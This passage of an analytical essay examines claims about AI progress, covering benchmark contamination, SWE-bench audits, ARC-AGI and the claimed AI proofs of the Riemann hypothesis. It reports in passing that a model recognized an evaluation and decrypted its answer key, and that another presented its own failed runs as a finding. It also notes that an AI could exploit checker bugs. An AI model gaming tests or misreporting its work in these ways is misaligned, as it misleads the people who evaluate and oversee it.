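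A different kind of system has solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had small models choose one move at a time, and repeated each question until one answer led all others by a set number of votes. If a model is right 99% of the time and there is only one rival answer, requiring a lead of four votes produces a wrong move about once in 96 million steps. The result shows that a system can make far fewer errors than the model it uses, but it doesn't test planning, because people divided the task into steps beforehand.

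Marcus calls the Apple result a knockout blow for language models, but he grants in Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs* that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. He answers that people invented computers to do such things without error. That is a fair demand of a machine, but it is a higher standard than human intelligence.

### Children learn language from far less

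A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens, at 0.8 words per token, is trained on 16 trillion words, more than 160,000 times as many. LeCun stresses that the child also sees, hears and touches things, but the gap in language is still very large.

Some of the gap between how much language models and children need to learn from comes from how developers train models. The BabyLM contest limits training data to 100 million words, and its organizers reported that the 2023 winners outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. But the contest mostly tests grammar and basic understanding, and such small models know little about the world. Large models also learn dozens of languages, along with law and chemistry, which no child does.

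The comparison with children supports a version of the methods claim, that current training uses data wastefully. It also weakens the forecast that progress will stall. Children show that much more efficient learning is possible, so a shortage of text need not be permanent. Whether engineers can match that efficiency is unknown, and it matters most in fields with little data.

### Progress where answers can be checked

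Marcus noticed in 2025 that companies were demonstrating their reasoning models mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so produce unlimited training data. He doubted that the method would work in the open-ended real world. Villalobos and colleagues were also unsure whether synthetic data would succeed in areas where answers are hard to check.

By September 2026 Astra could learn unfamiliar games and operate a computer, so the claim that progress is confined to mathematics and code is false. But a program can check success at those tasks too, so they don't refute the weaker claim that progress is faster where success is easy to check. Astra's much higher score on FrontierMath than on AutomationBench fits this weaker claim, though the two tests may simply differ in difficulty.

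The pattern could also be partly an illusion, because progress is easiest to measure where answers are easy to check. Improvements in teaching or negotiation may go unnoticed. In a fair comparison, experts would grade the work of successive models without knowing which model produced it. Some tasks would have an automatic check and others would not, but both kinds would be equally hard for the first model. The skeptic would also have to list the checkable tasks beforehand, to avoid explaining away a success by calling the task checkable afterward.

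It is also unclear how much reward training adds to what a model can already do. Shojaee and colleagues found that on an older set of mathematics problems, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models when they could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. The reasoning models did better on newer contest problems and on puzzles of medium difficulty. So on the older problems, the training may mostly have made an existing ability more reliable.

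### Can anyone test "interpolation"?

Under a strict mathematical definition, a new example is an interpolation if it is a weighted average of training examples, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. By this definition, the claim that models only interpolate is false. Binary strings of three digits are the corners of a cube, and no corner is an average of the others. The same is true of longer strings, so every new string is an extrapolation, including the even numbers that Marcus's networks copied correctly. In 2021 Balestriero, LeCun and a colleague found that new images, too, are almost never such averages of the training images.

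Skeptics usually make a looser claim, that a model fails when a case is too far from its training data. Testing this requires a measure of distance. If skeptics choose the measure after seeing the result, they can call any success "close" and any failure "far". To make the claim testable, they would name a feature in advance, such as a certain problem length or combination of rules, and check that no training example has it. They would then predict that accuracy on problems with that feature falls to about chance and stays there as models grow.

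Researchers can run this test on small networks because they control the training data. The Othello network passed one version, in which a quarter of the game tree was held out of training, and Marcus's networks failed another. The training data for the largest models is secret, so outsiders have to invent tasks after training ends. Sinha and colleagues came close to this by using running totals of random sequences that nobody had written down before.

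GPT-5 only combined familiar steps, looking up a number and adding it, in a new order, and a skeptic can call that interpolation. But most mathematical proofs also combine familiar steps in a new order, so a system that only interpolates in this sense could still do a great deal of original mathematics.

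## The argument that benchmark scores are contaminated

The companies that build the largest models keep their training data secret, so when a model answers a test question correctly, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it worked out the answer or saw it in training. Many skeptics argue that this contamination inflates benchmark scores, and some conclude that a high score is no evidence of ability. Researchers have found such inflation, but many models also do well on questions they cannot have seen.

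### What counts as contamination

Suppose a test includes the question, "A baker sells 12 loaves at $4 each and spends $15 on flour. How much money is left?" In exact contamination, the training data contains this question word for word, perhaps with its answer, $33. In paraphrased contamination, it contains the same question in other words or another language. In task-level contamination, it contains thousands of problems about shopkeepers and their costs, but not this one.

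Whether task-level contamination is a fault depends on what the test is for. A student who practices on old exam papers has not cheated and may have learned a lot of arithmetic, but the score no longer measures how well that student handles unfamiliar kinds of problems. *ConStat* defines contamination by its effect, as an artificially high score that does not generalize. By that definition, a model that saw the baker problem in training but could have solved it anyway is not contaminated.

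People often confuse contamination with other benchmark faults, such as wrong answer keys and scoring programs that reject correct answers. These faults are common and usually lower scores. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Developers who report selectively publish accurate scores but leave out disappointing ones. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) observes that company announcements, which highlight selected benchmarks, now largely define the state of the art. If two equally good models took 20 benchmarks, each would win about ten by chance, and each developer could report only the ones its model won.

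Even without leaked questions, a developer can also train towards a test by choosing data and methods that raise the score on it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to coaching a high-school student for the SAT.

Models can also find leaked answers during the test itself. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web, but papers and blog posts there include some of the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answer key. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of search ability, although decrypting an answer key also takes some skill.

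### How researchers look for it

The simplest way to check for contamination is to search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. Outsiders rarely have that data, and the search can flag examples that aren't contaminated. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that when OpenAI evaluated GPT-3, its search flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. But in the reading tests among them, the overlap came from the passages, and the questions and answers were not in the training data. The search also misses paraphrases. *CoreEval* (2025) cites work in which a model with 13 billion weights trained on reworded test questions without being detected and scored about as well as GPT-4.

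Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can check them for signs that it has memorized a dataset. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gives the model a few items from the dataset before the item being checked. These examples usually make the model more confident if the dataset is new to it, presumably because they reveal the style and format, but they can make it less confident if it trained on the dataset.

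Researchers can test for contamination even when they can see only a model's answers. In 2024 Chunyuan Deng and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hid one of the wrong options and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact wording 57% of the time. Some options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in a series, but Landgrebe and Smith are right that this success rate is hard to explain unless the model had seen the test.

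Erfan Nourbakhsh and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in 2026 and, as Landgrebe and Smith report, found no detection method that was consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three leading methods, including the one by Zawalski and colleagues, on 335 cases, and they gave the right answer in 201, or 60%. If a detector is right 60% of the time on both clean and contaminated tests, a verdict of "clean" raises a 50% chance that a test is clean to only 60%. One of the three methods worked on datasets as small as a typical benchmark, but only when the researchers also had similar questions that the model had certainly never seen.

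Later training can hide evidence that a model trained on test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) evaluated ten detection methods. They could detect this contamination in an ordinary model, but further reward training on clean problems concealed it. When the researchers trained an advanced reasoning model on test questions with worked solutions, its scores rose sharply, yet almost every method did about as well as guessing. A dishonest developer could exploit this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone who reports "no contamination detected" also state which method they used and what access they had.

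### Measuring the inflation

Researchers can also measure how much a score is inflated without knowing what was in the training data. They write new questions like the public ones and calculate:

gap = accuracy on public questions − accuracy on new questions

If the public and new questions are equally difficult, a much higher score on the public questions overstates how well the model handles such questions. If the new questions are harder, the gap between the scores reflects that difference in difficulty as well as any contamination.

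In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI applied this method to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and checked that human solvers found them about as hard as the old ones. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* reports that some models scored as much as 10% higher on GSM8K than on the new problems. In the first version of the study, Microsoft's Phi-3 scored almost 10 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than 68% of them. With tests of this size, the standard error of the gap is just under 2 points, so a gap of 10 is strong evidence of inflation, while a gap of 2 could easily be chance. A later revision put the largest gap at about 8 points, and the leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

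GSM-Symbolic, the Apple test described earlier that changed names and numbers, matches the difficulty of the original problems more closely because each new problem has the same structure as an old one. However, it can miss some memorization. If the baker's loaves cost $7 instead of $4, a model that memorized the answer "$33" will fail, but one that memorized the steps will pass. A model that never saw the original may also fail because the new numbers are awkward. GSM-Symbolic therefore mainly measures how sensitive a model is to small changes, while GSM1k measures performance on entirely new problems.

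Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but researchers have tested later ones the same way. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Most models did better on the 2024 problems, which were already on the web, than their 2025 results predicted. Each year has only 30 problems, though, so a few that happened to be easier for models than for people could have shifted every model's score in the same direction.

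Also in 2025, Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models the description of a software bug and asked which file contained it, without showing them any code. The best accuracy was 76% on bugs from SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, but only 53% on bugs from projects outside it. A good description often hints at the right file, which explains why models did fairly well on unfamiliar projects. The 23-point gap suggests that models relied partly on memory for SWE-bench, unless its projects have file names that are easier to guess.

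### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this subset later rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

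OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). That percentage can't be applied to the whole test, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and problems that are nearly impossible to pass will be concentrated among those. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside this sample.

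In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the bug report did not mention. These flaws make scores understate what models can do. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so the slowdown near 80% may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark.

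Contamination raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, a detail from later release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem, looking for signs that they had been trained on it. GPT-5.2 gave the exact code of one fix, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix when given only the problem's identification number. This is strong evidence that each model had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. It does not show how many points the exposure added to each model's score, because a model that can recite a fix may also be able to solve the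 problem without that exposure.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Landgrebe and Smith note that leading models scored about 23% on it when it was released in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70% on Verified. They concede that part of the gap reflects difficulty, because Pro's designers chose longer and harder tasks, and nobody can tell from the two scores how large that part is.

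SWE-bench Pro itself allows a better comparison, because some of its tasks come from public projects and others from companies' private code. At release, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, and GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Contamination could explain these gaps of about 5 and 8 points, but the private tasks could also be harder because the companies' code is unusual. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro, it found contamination much less often than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

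By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. But NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken. If Fable 5's score is for the public tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since the sound tasks alone would give it no more than 70%. It may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements, or some of the tests may have been too lenient. The rise from 23% to 80% is too large for broken tasks alone to explain, but they make the exact score unreliable.

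*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the benchmark. The second score would be especially useful because it would show directly how much the faults affect scores.

### A leaderboard based on votes

Chatbot Arena lets visitors type whatever they like instead of using a fixed set of questions. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, describes several distortions in these ratings. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

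Choosing the highest of many noisy ratings inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. Versions usually do differ, so some of the top version's lead may be real.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. Companies can use this data to learn what visitors ask and which answers they prefer. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study. But when Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, it took second place, and the released version later ranked 32nd. Meta had trained the submitted version towards voters' preferences, and no test questions had leaked.

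### Scores that a leak cannot explain

The claim that high scores show no ability can be tested. If models succeed only because they have seen the answers, their scores should collapse on new questions. Phi-3, however, kept about seven-eighths of its GSM8K score on problems written after its training data was collected. Mathis (2025) built a dataset for detecting contamination in mathematics and likewise concluded that contamination could not be the only reason for the models' recent success.

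Harder tests give the same result. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organizers choose new problems every year and keep them secret until the contest. FrontierMath is weaker evidence, because OpenAI paid for most of it and had many of the solutions. But Epoch withheld the solutions to 20 of the original 50 problems in the hardest tier. A model that could solve only the problems whose solutions OpenAI held would have scored around 60%, and Astra scored about 98%. Nobody could have leaked a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem either, because none was known.

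Some games also produce new test problems automatically. Slay the Spire is a strategy game with a different sequence of cards and enemies each time. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. A model may have read strategy guides, but so have many human players, and a guide does not contain the moves for a particular game. A skeptic can still reply that all these tasks resemble something in the training data, but that is the separate claim about interpolation.

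Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI's research group gave AI systems real freelance projects, such as design and data analysis, which usually have no single correct answer to memorize. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. This is rapid progress, but even the best system still failed about five projects in six, at a time when AI systems scored very well on many benchmarks.

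### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test with no leaked or faulty questions can still have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A driving theory exam, for example, may be a poor test of whether someone can park even if it tests knowledge of traffic law well.

Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, November 2026) compared that index with performance on Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the index, but when staff graded the models' work by hand against the standard for employees, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

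These percentages are shares of a grading checklist, not of jobs completed. In an October round with older models, the best average was also 65%, but Hong and colleagues say the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that checks only whether code is correct would not catch this, because the mistake was in interpreting the result.

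The 17-point difference is good evidence that a single index can hide large differences in practical work, but it doesn't show that either model's benchmark scores were contaminated. Epoch is one employer with unusual work, and its October round had only 11 tasks, so a model that happened to suit two or three of them could gain several points. The averages also understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

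Another test of professional work put the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, though it was weak at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. It led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software part, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. "Real work" covers too many abilities for one number to measure, so a claim that a model is overrated can be tested only if it specifies the kind of work.

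## When definitions change after a result

Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines have not done yet. Boosters often make the same complaint about skeptics, saying that once a machine passes a test, skeptics claim the test never measured intelligence. The skeptics are sometimes right, because a test can lack construct validity and people may notice only when a machine passes it in an unexpected way. Boosters can also lower a threshold until an existing product meets it.

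Three checks help to tell a fair correction from a way of protecting a view from evidence. The first is whether the person stated the threshold before the result. Someone who said in 2015 that passing a bar exam would not count has not changed their threshold when a model passes one. The second is whether the old test turned out to measure something else. A critic should be able to show from how the machine passed that it did not need the ability in question. The third is whether the new threshold predicts anything, such as failure at a named task. A critic who says only that the machine lacks "true" intelligence has made no prediction that can be tested.

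### Chess and the Turing test

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He expected any program that good to have general intelligence, and thought it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

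Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He said that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it did not. This was a fair correction. He had published his threshold, so anyone could see that his forecast had failed. Engineers could explain how Deep Blue chose its moves, and that method would not help it with poetry. His new view also implied that better chess programs would not learn to converse, and for decades they did not. Still, a person who was wrong about chess should be less confident about which other tasks require thought.

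The Turing test is a harder case. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen, about 25 years after Turing's date, questioners correctly identified GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time, well below his threshold.

The same study gives good reasons to doubt that the five-minute test measures intelligence. Without the instruction to play a human character, GPT-4.5 passed for the human only 36% of the time, although its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a person's statements back into questions, passed 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. The results therefore depend heavily on conversational manner and on what questioners expect a machine to sound like.

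Many skeptics had rejected the Turing test long before 2025. Searle did so in 1980, and in 2014 Marcus proposed replacing it with questions about a television program that the machine had just watched. Neither changed his standard in response to GPT-4.5. Others had made the test stricter in advance. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. A skeptic who now asks for longer conversations can point to those rules, but one who accepted the five-minute version until a machine passed it has to admit first that their forecast failed.

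### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much it practiced and how unfamiliar the tasks are. If two people reach the same level at chess, one after ten games and the other after a thousand, the faster learner is more intelligent in this sense. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data.

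In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of the games described earlier. ARC Prize's results show how quickly scores rose:

| Version | Score near launch | Later score | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 20% (best program in a 2020 contest) | 87.5% (preview of OpenAI's o3, December 2024) | 75.7% within the cost limit; OpenAI had trained the model on public ARC tasks |
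| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% (released version of o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | The released o3 differed from the preview |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Under 1% (leading models) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 70.3% with the standard setup; 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models |

Replacing the first version was reasonable. Entrants in the 2020 contest had together solved about half of its hidden tasks, largely by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations, which takes little intelligence in Chollet's sense. Chollet was also working on the second version before o3's result came out. On the day of that result, he predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the new test, and it scored far below that.

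He also said then that he would change his mind and accept that AGI had arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This threshold implies predictions, but it has no time limit, and a determined designer might always find one more task. The low scores at launch are also weak evidence, because the designers look for tasks that current models fail. The time models take to catch up is more informative. They took five years on the first version, at most 20 months on the second, and about six months on the third, if one counts the 99.9% that GPT-6 Astra reached in September with the more generous harness.

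### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number *x* above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, adding up these chances would give an estimate of the number of primes up to *n*. The hypothesis is that the true number never differs from this estimate by much more than √*n*. When *n* is one million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 129, while √*n* is 1,000. Computers had confirmed the pattern up to very large values of *n*, but counting could not prove it for every *n*.

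On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and source code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code is about 17 million lines long. He tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

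A few months earlier, in August, a member of Anthropic's staff had simply asked Claude to try the problem. Claude did not find a proof, but it raised a bound in a related result from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge instead worked with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter, in which he says he set out to combine two ideas that already worked together in a much simpler setting, and guided Claude to a comparable situation in the full problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." He credits Claude with a technical choice that he thinks will astonish other mathematicians.

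The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its library of formalized mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof. They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before Alpöge's announcement, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof met each one:

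1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others in different programming languages. Two of these come with a proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false argument.

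### Sorting the reactions

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, written two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AGI had arrived. He argued that if it had, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. His argument combines a factual claim, that current AI could not have found the proof alone, with a definition that requires AGI to work without guidance. He had used that condition before the proof, as several of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Brundage specify "little or no human involvement". Still, needing guidance is weak evidence that a worker lacks general intelligence, since doctoral students need it too.

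Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, which he considers a feat of brute force that did not generalize. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had called September's Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment," but Scientific American took him to mean a major change in how people think about machine intelligence. Marcus's comparison fits in one respect, because Lean and Mathlib are special-purpose tools and people spent years writing Mathlib's two million lines. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and holds conversations.

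Whether the method generalizes is an empirical question. Marcus expects it to be of little use in biology, business or robotics, where nothing can check an answer as Lean does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, expects it to work for anything people can definitely test, including AI research itself. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis for three decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so he is not choosing the threshold after seeing the result. Both expect progress where there is a reliable test, and they disagree mainly about how much of the world has one.

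Marcus said that, as far as he had heard, the proof had not yet introduced any new techniques or concepts. That assessment may not hold up. Alpöge describes one of the two starting ideas as already "new and shocking", and Neuroskeptic (2026) reports in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that experts find the argument brilliantly creative. Mathematicians will be able to judge how new it is once they have worked through it.

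De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They point out that for most of history a proof was something mathematicians could understand, share and check for themselves. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read them all.

De Toffoli and Duede's objection is decades old, although the site that published their essay advertises a "radical new definition" of proof, which makes it sound as though they changed the definition to exclude Claude. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could check by hand, and in 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting their result as a proof would change what "proof" means. Chalmers's method of banning the contested word works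 well here. Without "proof", one can say that the Lean code is a certificate that the hypothesis is true, and that nobody has yet explained why it is true. De Toffoli and Duede could agree with the Lean community on both points, so their disagreement is about the word "proof".

Aaronson's title makes fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots", and his post consists mostly of predictions. He bet that the proof would stand, because no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. He also warned that Lean has had bugs that an AI could exploit to "prove" something false, which is why the independent checkers matter. He expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, but Alpöge thinks others will simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately". They could settle this by agreeing on a test, such as whether a number theorist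 teaches the whole proof in a graduate course by a certain date.

| Claim | Made by | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI could not have found the proof alone. | Marcus | Prediction | Unguided attempts at comparable problems |
| A system that needs guidance is not AGI. | Marcus | Definition | No observation |
| The method will help little outside mathematics. | Marcus | Prediction | Results in other fields |
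| A proof must be intelligible to people. | De Toffoli and Duede | Definition | No observation |
| The proof will stand. | Aaronson | Prediction | The Lean community certified it a day later |
| Explaining the proof will take years. | Aaronson | Prediction | The date of a readable version that experts accept |

### Did the next result need human guidance?

Within two weeks there was a new case to set against Marcus's claim about guidance, and it concerned the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians call a line like this an invariant subspace because the motion takes no point out of it. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a kind of space physicists use in quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

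Researchers had worked on the question since the 1930s, as Antipov (2026) recounts in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew the claim because of a gap in the proof. Two more mathematicians separately claimed the same answer in 2023. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, written solely by Claude, that proves the answer is no. Claude built a counterexample as the limit of operators on increasingly large finite-dimensional spaces, and showed that assuming it has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

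*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) gives the order of events from the paper. On November 5, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction by OpenAI for an easier problem. It borrowed the idea of building an operator from blocks but linked the blocks differently. An internal research model found the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it, and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

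The Lean version has only 3,753 lines. Go Check Yourself, a website that audits such claims, rebuilt it from the source, and three separate checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space, not the more general Banach spaces, where mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s.

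This is evidence against the idea that current AI needs an expert to steer it to a major result, since according to Anthropic, the mathematicians' main contribution came after the proof existed. The strength of the evidence depends on what the researchers told the model before November 14 and how many other problems it tried and failed to solve. Borrowing from OpenAI does not weaken the evidence, because human mathematicians build on published work too.

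Torres cites a Quanta report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, and Neuroskeptic says other AI agents have since produced serious proofs with no human input. The general claim that AI cannot do important mathematics without guidance now looks false. Marcus's narrower claim about the Riemann hypothesis may still be true, and the failed attempt in August supports it, at least for the model of that time. Researchers can no longer test it cleanly because future models may train on the published proof. They could instead give a model a list of open problems with a fixed prompt and publish the complete logs, including failures.

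The short paper also limits what De Toffoli and Duede's definition implies. Mathematicians can read its five pages, and Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation within days. So the Riemann proof is unintelligible because of its length, not because an AI wrote it.

### Boosters' thresholds

OpenAI announced its "AGI era" in September 2026 without showing that Astra met the economic definition of AGI in the company's charter. Astra's low score on AutomationBench gives some reason to doubt that it did. Brockman's personal view that AGI had arrived implies a different threshold, which he did not state.

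Huang, who said at the same time that AGI had arrived, had been more specific in March 2024. He told an audience at Stanford that within five years AI would do well on any test people could list, and that AGI could therefore be near by that definition but might be further off under others. His 2026 claim is at least arguable by the test standard, but he did not say that he was using it. An announcement that AGI has arrived, without a definition, is consistent with any observation, and a skeptic's claim that a machine lacks "true" intelligence has the same fault.

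A financial threshold is much more precise. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's early investors. The companies fixed this number in advance, and an accountant can check it. But it measures profit rather than capability. The oil company Saudi Aramco made about $161 billion in profit in 2022, and an AI that its developer gave away would make none, however capable it was. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This keeps OpenAI from judging its own claim, but the panel still needs a definition.

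Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In November 2026 he put the chance of it before 2028 at about 65%, according to Digg. In a 2011 interview he had already given even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2028. His proposed test is demanding, although the word "Minimal" might suggest that he lowered the bar as the date approached. After the agent passes a broad set of human tasks, a team would spend months searching for an ordinary cognitive task that it fails, and one failure would deny it the label. If Forrester is right that no current model learns a colleague's preferences over months, no current model qualifies. Legg's forecast is therefore a real prediction, and his threshold is close to Chollet's.

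### Hassabis's 1911 test

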